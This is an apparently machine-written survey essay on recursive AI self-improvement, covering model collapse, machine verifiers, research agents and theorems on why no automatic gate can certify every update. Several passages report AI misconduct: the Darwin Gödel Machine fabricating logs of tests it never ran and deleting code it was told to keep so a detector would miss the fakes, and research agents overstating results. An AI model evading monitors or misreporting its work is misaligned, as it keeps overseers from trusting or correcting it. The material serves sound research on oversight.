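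The schedule 1/(t+2) removed all error when the standard was fixed, but it fails when the standard drifts. It makes the model an equal average of its starting point and every past standard, so old preferences count as much as new ones. The gap grows by about d/2 per round and reaches roughly ten percentage points after 100 rounds. If the drift continues, the gap also grows without limit under any other schedule that fades to zero, so correction can never fade out.

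Steady drift in one direction is a severe assumption. The share of users who want short explanations can't rise above 100%, so the drift has to stop eventually. If the shifts were equally likely to go either way, many would cancel out, and with the same numbers the typical gap would be about 0.6 points instead of four. Human standards may move as people learn and their circumstances change, so how far correction can safely be reduced depends on how fast and how steadily those standards move.

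### How copying loses rare outputs

Without correction, learning from limited samples can also cause correct methods to be lost. Suppose 1% of A's solutions use an unusual but correct method, and B learns from 100 solutions. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. In that case, if B learns exactly what it sees, it will never use the method, and neither will any successor that learns only from B.

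Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each model learns the exact frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous model, each round preserves, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/N of the diversity. Half the diversity is lost after 69 rounds with 100 examples per round, and after about 6,900 rounds with 10,000.

This process favours neither good outputs nor bad ones, so the expected share of each kind stays the same from one round to the next, even though the actual share varies randomly until only one kind is left. If 90% of the solutions are right at the start, the loop has a 90% chance of ending with only right solutions and a 10% chance of ending with only wrong ones. In the first case, accuracy would rise from 90% to 100% by chance, but developers might think the model had learned something.

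"Model collapse" is the degradation that can happen when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to it by studying loops in which each model trained only on its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) examined what would happen if developers kept the old data and added the new data to it.

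Researchers trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. When the new data replaced the old, the models got worse at predicting real test stories in every model size and setting tested. When the data accumulated, the models stayed as good or got slightly better. The larger training set didn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories also got worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that kept this loop stable was not human writing.

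Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed simple linear models. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but with accumulation it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

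Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that after G generations of accumulation, the original data makes up only 1/G of the training set. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that models can stay accurate even as this share goes to zero, if they respond smoothly to small changes in their parameters and meet some other standard statistical conditions. In one of their examples that violate these conditions, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

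Training on AI output does not always cause collapse, and experiments on mixing real and synthetic data have given varied results. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small proportion of synthetic data did serious damage in some settings, while in others developers avoided collapse or even benefited. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) links the outcome to the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain and the growth of the training set.

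Avoiding collapse is also a weaker goal than improving. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a simplified language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. Error is the average squared distance from the true frequencies. With 1,000 examples per round, replacing all the data with synthetic data eventually makes the error 1,000 times as large as the first model's. Accumulating data across rounds limits it to about 2.6 times. If each new training set contains 10% fresh real data and the old data is discarded, the paper's formula gives a long-run error of about 5.2 times the first model's.

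Those numbers seem to favor old data over fresh data, but the order reverses when the training sets keep growing. A constant share of fresh real data then reduces the error to zero, while a loop that only reuses its original data never does better than its first model. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a broader version of this limit on reuse for a large class of error measures. If the second round adds no new information about the truth, then for any estimate based on its data, some estimate based on the original data is at least as good. But the developers may not have found that estimate the first time, so another round of computation can still make up for poor use of the original data.

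### Three loops that agree with themselves

Zenil and colleagues compared a closed loop with two that received outside evidence. They reused the 48 hidden programs from their other experiment, all drawn from a catalogue of 11,250. Each loop started with eight binary digits of a program's output and tried to identify the program. Eight binary digits can form only 256 patterns, so on average about 44 programs in the catalogue fit each pattern.

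Each loop then ran for 14 rounds, adding one digit to its evidence per round. In the closed loop, the program that currently looked best supplied the digit. In another loop, the true program supplied the digit at a randomly chosen position. The last loop also got its digits from the true program, but chose the position where the leading candidates disagreed most. The researchers then tested how well each loop predicted 64 further digits.

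| Loop | Accuracy on further digits | Programs identified | Average rounds needed | Agreement with its own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed self-training | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 | 100% |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 | 100% |
| True digits where candidates disagree | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 | 100% |

(The averages count a program that the loop never identified as 15 rounds.)

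The closed loop's accuracy hardly changed. But all three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this internal measure could not show which of them were improving.

The closed loop was bound to fail by design, because a digit predicted by the leading program can't count against that program. The loop could therefore never detect that its first guess was wrong. The other two were helped by a catalogue that contained the correct answer and by evidence that was always true. The experiment illustrates the argument clearly but doesn't measure how often real AI systems get stuck this way. Zenil and colleagues list tests with deliberately misleading starting assumptions as future work.

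### Where the signal can come from

If an outside verifier filters a model's output, the verifier's knowledge determines the long-run result of retraining on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses models that retrain repeatedly on outputs a verifier has accepted. They improve at first because the verifier removes random errors, but they eventually converge on what the verifier knows, and a biased verifier leads them away from the truth. A good verifier can be very valuable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than the full human-written dataset.

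Another AI model may be a poor choice of verifier if it makes the same mistakes. Zenil and colleagues compared the predictions of 26 versions of language models on simple number sequences. The behaviour that their reference programs couldn't explain had a correlation of 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models in different families, so even models from different families were not fully independent. They chose this comparison after seeing other results and describe it as exploratory.

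The mathematics doesn't require the signal to come from a person, so an instrument, the rules of a game or a proof checker can also provide it. Stored human data can too, within limits. With 10,000 stored ratings, developers can estimate the share of users who prefer short explanations with a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the loop has no other information, rewriting or reusing the ratings won't make the estimate more precise. If that share drifts by 0.2 percentage points per round, the ratings will be four points out of date after 20 rounds.

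Developers could keep up with such a change by asking a fresh sample of users every few rounds which explanations they prefer. That would be enough even if no person reviewed the proposed changes to the model.

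## Which machine checks can take the place of human judgement

An outside signal doesn't have to come from a person, so machines could take over one kind of judgement at a time. There are good arguments for seeing human correction as temporary in this way. A test suite can run all 40,000 exercises in B's training data, while a programmer has time to read a few hundred. The suite also applies the same standard to every exercise.

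Human judgement can be inconsistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recount how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A machine that makes mistakes can still replace such reviewers if it judges better than they do.

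Some machine evaluators are more reliable than others. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far people can trust them, and the most reliable ones apply to the fewest tasks.

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the stated rules | Formal mathematics and some software | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
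| Tests and other measured results | The output worked in the cases tried | Code, simulations and tasks with a measurable result | Untried cases can fail, and a system can learn to pass the tests without doing the task |
| Learned judge | A trained model rates the output highly | Almost any text or image | The judge has biases, and training can exploit them |
| The model's own confidence | The output agrees with the model's other outputs | Anything the model can answer | Confident mistakes score as well as correct answers |

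Chen and colleagues observe that systems have improved themselves most where they used evaluators near the top of this ranking. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

### Go and formal proof

The rules of Go determine the winner as reliably as a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. In 2017 DeepMind used them to train AlphaGo Zero without human games. Earlier versions had started by learning to imitate expert moves, but this one started by playing at random. In each position, a search tried many continuations and found a better move than the neural network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game.

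The loop also tested each new network against the current best one, replacing the current one only if the new network won more than 55% of 400 games. An equally strong network would pass that test by luck about 2% of the time. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also trained a similar network on expert games. It predicted expert moves better but played worse. If the gate had measured agreement with experts, it would have selected the weaker network.

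People still wrote the rules, chose the scoring system, specified that a rotated board is equivalent to the original, and decided that the goal was to win. The same evaluator would not suit a program meant to teach beginners, because it would reward the program for beating them.

Machines can take over much of the checking in formal mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds per line, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*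 (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean can check the steps of a proof so that people don't have to, but it can't establish that the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This fits into a few lines of Lean, but those lines rely on definitions elsewhere. Someone has to confirm that the function in the file is the usual zeta function, that the statement excludes only the zeros at negative even integers, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

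Suppose the statement had covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true only because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Definitions can also behave unexpectedly. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. A theorem that subtracts natural numbers may therefore differ from the one its author intended.

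Checking a few lines and their definitions is far easier than checking 17 million lines. It is especially easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, because mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. But if an AI system invents a definition and proves a theorem about it, people have to work out what the definition describes before they know what the system has achieved.

Formal checks on software have the same limit. Suppose the developers ask A for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The developers also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

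### Tests, measurements and programs that mark themselves

Running a program is less conclusive than proving it correct, but it works for many more tasks. Absolute Zero, which invents its own reasoning tasks, depends on running programs. It gives a model three kinds of problem: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits several examples.

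The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. If it solves a problem in one of four attempts, it earns 0.75 for writing that problem. It earns nothing for problems it always or never solves, so training favours problems near the limit of its ability. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with seven billion parameters gained about ten points on average across coding and mathematics tests. The model had learned from human writing before this training, but people wrote none of the new problems and marked none of the answers.

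Accurate rewards don't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe a series of training runs on coding tasks in which every reward came from a reliable check. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The training method caused the instability, and standard techniques for limiting how far the model changed didn't prevent it. Developers in this position need to notice the fall and return to an earlier version of the model. Software can do both automatically if it keeps testing the model.

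The check is less reliable if the model writes the tests as well as the code. Suppose a function should round 2.5 up to 3. The model may mistakenly write code that rounds it down to 2 and a test that expects 2, and the test will pass. Chen and colleagues report that tests written by models tend to contain the same errors as the code they accompany.

Robots are often evaluated by physical results, such as whether a gripper held an object. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, recommend a final audit on tasks the robot hasn't practised, with results that never feed back into its updates. Such an audit needs measurements rather than opinions, but someone still has to make sure that the measurements reflect real success. Robot time is also much scarcer than computing time.

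A system that can edit its own evaluator may be able to score well without doing the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own software and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds it raised its success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who built it, also found that it sometimes produced logs of tests it had never run.

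The researchers tried to have the system stop producing false logs, and scored its attempts by looking for markers that the software printed whenever it used a tool. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, which it had been instructed to leave alone. The false logs continued, but the detector could no longer identify them. The researchers found out because they could trace every change in the archive.

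In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, the MetaRSI paper, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of testing inside a loop can show whether a higher score comes from a better system or an easier definition of success. They therefore place the final evaluator, its tasks and the rule for releasing a new version where no part of the system can change them. This protects the evaluator from the system, but the choice of evaluator still matters. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine needs outside benchmarks and criteria written by people to keep improving.

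### Judges, votes and self-criticism

Learned judges can assess an essay or an explanation that no test suite covers. One early comparison in the survey found that language models agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, but also favoured answers because of their position, length or resemblance to the judge's own writing. Several AI judges may share such preferences, so their agreement can be less informative than it looks.

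A judge can also miss a fault because it sees only the finished text. In the ResearchArena project, coding agents wrote research papers. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers matched the average score of human submissions to a leading conference. That result looked overstated once the reviewers could also examine the code and data, and human reviewers reached the same conclusion. Machines can do some of this closer inspection too, so sometimes an unreliable automated judge needs better evidence rather than a human replacement.

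At the bottom of the ranking, the only evidence is the model's own output. Training on majority votes shows why this can work for a while. Suppose A answers each of 100 mathematics questions many times. It chooses between two answers to each question, and it gives its favourite 70% of the time. The favourite is right for 70 questions and wrong for 30. A single answer is then right with probability

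0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If the developers reward A for matching its own majority answer, it learns to give its most common answer to each question every time. Its accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, although nobody supplied a correct answer. But A now always gets the other 30 questions wrong, when previously it got them right 30% of the time. Further voting can't correct these mistakes, because A now gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

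A model could also earn full marks by answering "1" to everything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. At first, models trained on majority votes improved about as much as models trained on correct answers. With longer training, the performance of the majority-vote models suddenly collapsed because they had learned to give the same final answer to every question.

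R-Zero, another system that starts without human-written tasks, has the model set its own problems and uses majority votes to decide which answers are correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, found that 79% of the answers chosen this way were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. The problems had become harder, so the votes were least reliable on the problems from which the model had most to learn. Absolute Zero avoids this difficulty because it gets the right answer by running a program, whether or not the model could have predicted the result.

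Asking a model to criticise its own work adds no outside evidence either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from 2024 revise their own answers over ten rounds. The experiment covered 144 series of answers to tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round.

Without an outside check, the models soon changed their answers less and less. DeVilling measured the difference between successive answers on a scale from 0, for identical texts, to 1. The average fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed about the same or fell slightly. After an outside check, the models' changes were 28% larger than before it.

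Chen and colleagues interpret this as restored progress, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A larger change can make an answer worse, and DeVilling doesn't report that the check made answers more accurate. A misleading hint might have changed the amount of rewriting just as much. The stronger evidence is that accuracy didn't improve without a check, though newer and larger models might do better.

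### Research without an answer key

Research is a harder test of the temporary view, because a good research project needs sound decisions before there is any result to check. Owen and Bye report on a test that gives agents a clear score but requires them to come up with the idea themselves. The agents had to match a human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

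GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt reached the 15% mentioned earlier, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but they didn't fully solve the task either. The agents fell short because they didn't find a good enough idea, not because of weak checking, since a reliable score was available throughout.

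Kirgis and colleagues removed the score as well. In their experiment, which Salvaggio describes, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions. They scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

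The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also left more than half of the model budget unspent.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later raised. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. In this case, machines were fairly good at recognising that the work was poor but much worse at finding a better approach.

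Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a single badly designed agent doesn't explain the result. The result may still become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

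Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its own researchers is more favourable to the machines, but its scope is narrower. If the best model's suggestions won at constant rates of 64% after a bad choice and 20% after a good one, the model would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their choices were bad. Anthropic deliberately selected which moments to compare, so its data can't show how common bad choices are.

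The comparison suggests that a model could offer a useful second opinion when a project is going badly, even if its suggestions are usually worse when the project is going well. But a person or a reliable program would first have to recognise how the project is going.

### Does checking matter more than ability?

Tan and colleagues propose five "laws" of recursive self-improvement, the first of which is that verification, not capability, determines where it can work. If this is right, developers who want self-improvement in a new field should build better checks before better models.

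To test the law, Tan and colleagues collected 45 self-improving systems and counted 55 loops across 22 fields. They placed each field on one of five rungs, according to how a benchmark of its practical work checks the results. The first rung is executable tests and exact answers, the second is simulations, the third is reproductions of published results, the fourth is experiments with instruments, and the fifth is expert judgement with no correct answer to compare against. Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields on the first three rungs.

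Fields where checking was harder had fewer loops (correlation −0.75). Fields where models were more capable had more loops (correlation 0.64 across the 17 fields with a suitable capability score). In those 17 fields, the link with difficulty of checking was still −0.67 after the researchers controlled for capability. The link with capability fell to 0.45 after they controlled for difficulty of checking, and was no longer statistically significant.

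This is weaker support for the law than it sounds. With only 17 fields, a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the second figure of about −0.06 to 0.77. The data are therefore consistent both with capability having no separate effect and with it having an effect as large as that of checking.

The census also counted only systems that reported a score on a named benchmark. This excluded loops in fields without benchmarks, so the selection favours fields where checking is easy. The count shows only where researchers have built loops, rather than where loops would work. AI researchers may build many loops for software simply because they know software well.

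Five of the capability scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and all five are for fields with no loops. Newer scores would probably be higher, which would weaken the link between capability and loops and so support the law. However, many of the scores come from exams. In six fields where Tan and colleagues compared an exam with practical work, the practical score was 35 to 83 points lower. So history and medicine may lack loops partly because models can't yet do the job.

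The principle is most convincing as advice about particular tasks. Law is one of the fields on the lowest-trust rung, but the only loop in that field classified criminal charges, a task with known answers. It didn't need a machine that could judge every legal argument. Similarly, developers can automate the checks on A's code while people continue to judge its explanations.

Tan and colleagues' second law, that evidence about a system stops being reliable when the system changes, also matters for replacing people. A judge that agreed with people about A's explanations may be wrong about B's, especially if B was trained to score well with that judge. The developers would need to compare the judge with people again before relying on it for the next round. The third law is that an ability can sit either in a model's weights or in the software around it, with different tradeoffs, and the fourth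 is the rule about keeping the final evaluator out of the system's reach.

The fifth law is that no loop creates capability, so every real gain comes from outside the loop. AlphaGo Zero looks like a counterexample, because it began with random moves and became stronger than any person. Tan and colleagues count a verifier's rulings as outside information, so they can answer that the rules of Go supplied this information by determining the winner of every game. On that reading, the law allows a loop with a reliable evaluator to go far beyond human ability without further human judgement. The law therefore supports the temporary view wherever such an evaluator exists.

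### Choosing what is worth checking

The failures in research don't show that people will always be needed to choose a direction when the goal is fixed. A move in Go is also a choice that nobody can check immediately, and AlphaGo Zero learned to choose well from the results of finished games. An agent could learn to choose experiments in a similar way if each project ended in a trustworthy score, as it does in the test by Owen and Bye.

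Cost explains part of the difference. At the $3,000 per project that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for the model alone, 4.9 million attempts would cost nearly $15 billion. Language models may need far fewer attempts, because they start with far more knowledge than AlphaGo Zero had. But the expense makes the choice of what to try much more important. Tan and colleagues note that a laboratory that can afford only fifty experiments a month cares most about which ones to run.

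It is harder to score whether the goal itself is still worthwhile. Chen and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people replace what is important with what they can measure. A better evaluator can make this problem worse by scoring the wrong thing more precisely. In one study from the survey, records of earlier failures helped agents make progress but sometimes kept capable agents from leaving the approach that had already failed.

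Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to measure whether a system can change its goals sensibly. One is to see whether it abandons a line of work whose score is still rising, and whether later events prove that decision right. Another is to measure how much evidence it needs before it drops an outdated goal. These tests would be worth building, but someone has to decide what counts as being proved right.

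Suppose A's test scores keep rising as it writes better solutions in a programming language that its users are abandoning. Usage figures could reveal the problem without anyone reading the code, and a system with access to them could switch languages by itself. But they couldn't show whether users would rather learn to program than have A write their programs, because nobody has offered users that choice yet.

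## Why no automatic gate can be certain that an update is an improvement

A proof checker or a test suite can be very reliable for one kind of task. But to leave every update to a machine, developers would need a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else, whatever the system proposes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computer program can be such a gate.

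We can treat an AI system as a program, since a model's weights and the software that runs them together make up one long file. Each program has a true score, which depends on what the program does and not on how its code is written. There may be no way to compute this score. For example, if a program has run for a week without giving an answer, no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. The gate is another program, which receives the current system and a candidate and always stops with a verdict of "accept" or "reject".

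A gate is sound if every update it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement. A gate that rejects every update is sound, because it never accepts a bad one, and a gate that accepts every update is complete. The theorem shows that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete.

### A candidate that does the opposite

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current system, A, stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. A candidate B is then an improvement if it scores 1.

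Now suppose that someone has a gate that is both sound and complete. An adversary can write B so that it follows these steps:

1. Run the gate on the question of whether B should replace A.
2. If the verdict is "accept", output 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", output 1.

If the gate accepts B, then B outputs 0 and is no better than A, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement and isn't sound. If the gate rejects B, then B outputs 1 and is better than A, so the gate has rejected an improvement and isn't complete. The gate always accepts or rejects, so it can't be both sound and complete.

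B needs a description of its own code to submit to the gate. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that programs can be written to use such a description, and programmers write small programs that print their own code.

The argument also works for more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a set of tasks, as long as the score depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. B then imitates the worse program if the gate accepts B, and the better program if the gate rejects B. Moser and colleagues wrote their main theorems in Lean, so a computer can check the proofs.

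In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise prove that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. Moser and colleagues describe a specific candidate update that defeats an automatic gate by using the gate's own verdict. They see this as an extreme form of what happens in practice when a system learns what its evaluator rewards and optimises for that.

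### Why search, chance and secrecy don't help

Suppose a search program has to find only one improvement instead of judging every candidate, which might seem easier. The program can read the complete code of whatever generates the proposals. It must either return a proposal that is an improvement or correctly report that there are none.

An adversary can defeat this program too. The generator offers one new candidate, followed by endless copies of A. The candidate runs the search program and outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it doesn't. If the search selects the candidate, it has chosen a non-improvement. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on offer, either by returning a copy of A or by reporting that there was no improvement.

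A gate that flips coins is also impossible, even if it only has to be right with a probability of at least two thirds for each candidate. If one existed, a program without any randomness could work through every possible sequence of coin flips, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if the total is at least one half. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out.

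Keeping the gate's code secret helps, because an adversary who can't run the gate can't write B. But a candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so the developers can't claim that the gate is right about all candidates. Secrecy also weakens over time, because each verdict gives the proposing system some information about how the gate decides. A gate that remembers earlier candidates has the same problem, since for every state of its memory, some candidate defeats it in that state.

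### What a time limit restores and what it hides

These are worst-case results. A gate might be wrong only about strange programs that nobody would ever propose, so the theorems don't rule out useful gates or successful self-improvement. They also assume that programs can run with no time limit, while developers normally stop a test that takes too long.

Suppose a gate considers at most 100 proposals and allows ten seconds for each task and a similar time for generating each proposal. It can run every candidate, count the correct answers that arrive in time, and choose one that scores higher than the current system. By that score, the gate never accepts a non-improvement, and it always finds an improvement if there is one among the 100. B can't make this gate err, because B would have to run the whole gate, including all its ten-second tests, to compute the verdict, and its own ten seconds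 would run out long before it finished.

Such limits restore the guarantee of improvement only for the score measured within them. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. In a version with six tasks, the true score counts every task the system eventually gets right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right within ten seconds. The original system gets all six right but takes eleven seconds on each. Every update makes one slow task fast enough to count and causes another slow task to fail.

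| Version | Right within 10 seconds | Right after 11 seconds | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each one is an improvement by the gate's own measure, but the system loses half of its ability. This happens without an adversary or a self-referential program.

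A longer test exposes the loss. If the developers allow 20 seconds per task after the second update, the original system scores 6 and the current one scores 4. They can then restore the original if they kept a copy. Moser and colleagues recommend using a fast test in every round and a longer one occasionally. Even the longer test can be too short. If the slow answers had taken 30 seconds, a 20-second test would have shown the same rising scores as the 10-second test. It is also an open question how quickly such losses can grow if the proposing system adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

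A limited test can also miss an agent's potential to improve itself further. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between this potential and benchmark scores in self-modifying coding agents. A gate that keeps the highest scorer may therefore discard the agent that would have had the best successors.

### Updates that come with a proof

Developers can keep soundness if they give up completeness. The classic example is the Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment and a formula for its goal, such as expected future reward. It then searches for a proof that making a particular change now would achieve more than leaving the code as it is.

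If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for other changes, so a small improvement isn't enough if waiting for a better one has a higher expected value. Once the machine finds the required proof, it makes the change, which can replace even the part of its code that searches for proofs.

If the axioms are true, every change the machine makes is an improvement by the formula. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, though, and Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many of these for their simple score. A program could list all the provable improvements by working through every possible proof. But no program can list all the true improvements, because some are improvements only because the current system will run forever, and there is no general way to confirm that. The list of provable improvements must therefore be missing some true ones. If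 only finitely many were missing, a program could add them to complete the list, so infinitely many must be missing.

People can get past this limit because they can adopt a change without a proof that it is useful. They often do so because the change worked well in trials, and they can also decide that a new axiom is reasonable. They lose the guarantee, but they may gain an improvement that the machine would have had to ignore. Schmidhuber isn't worried by the limit because, without such a proof, "humans cannot do much either," but this understates what people can do.

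Zhang and colleagues observe that developers of practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark results. Nobody can describe a language model and its users precisely enough to prove that a change to the model's weights will help those users.

### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A system that relies on proofs has a further problem if its successor relies on them too. Suppose system A acts only after proving the action safe, and is considering whether to build B, which would follow the same rule with the same axioms. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, especially if B is meant to be more capable, so it needs a general argument that any action B proves safe really is safe.

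Because B has the same axioms as A, A would in effect have to prove that everything A can prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. So A can justify trusting B's proofs only for individual statements that A could have proved itself. A could justify trusting a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

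Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it for idealised agents that reason by logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch first proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. These proofs depend on strong assumptions, including one they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The obstacle therefore applies to systems that require proof, and doesn't prevent a system from choosing a successor based on test results.

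Yudkowsky and Herreshoff preferred proofs to tests because small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk with each modification.

### Gates that are useful without being certain

Statistical gates can limit this build-up of risk by becoming stricter. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a test on fresh examples and set a total allowance for error. With an allowance of 5%, the k-th test may wrongly accept a non-improvement with a probability of at most

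5% / (k(k + 1))

The allowed chance of accepting a non-improvement is 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. These chances never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement stays below that limit however many updates the system proposes. In one set of simulations, a much looser gate adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. It accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of the 40-round runs.

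Stricter tests need more evidence. Suppose a candidate is really two percentage points better, and the developers want an 80% chance of accepting it. By the paper's formula for one simple type of test, about 51,000 examples are enough for the first test, but the hundredth needs about 113,000. More efficient types may need fewer. The guarantee also covers only the average score on a fixed set of tasks, which a rare catastrophic failure might hardly change, so it doesn't fully address the concern about catastrophes.

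A gate can also be so strict that it rejects every update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates for agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. The experiments used two language models and three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. Two gates based on the method of Wu and colleagues accepted no harmful updates, but one of them accepted no updates at all, and the other accepted only three in 30 runs.

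Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that do serious harm, rather than the chance of accepting even one. They compared it with a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on the examples used for selection. The averages below use separate test examples.

| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
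|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

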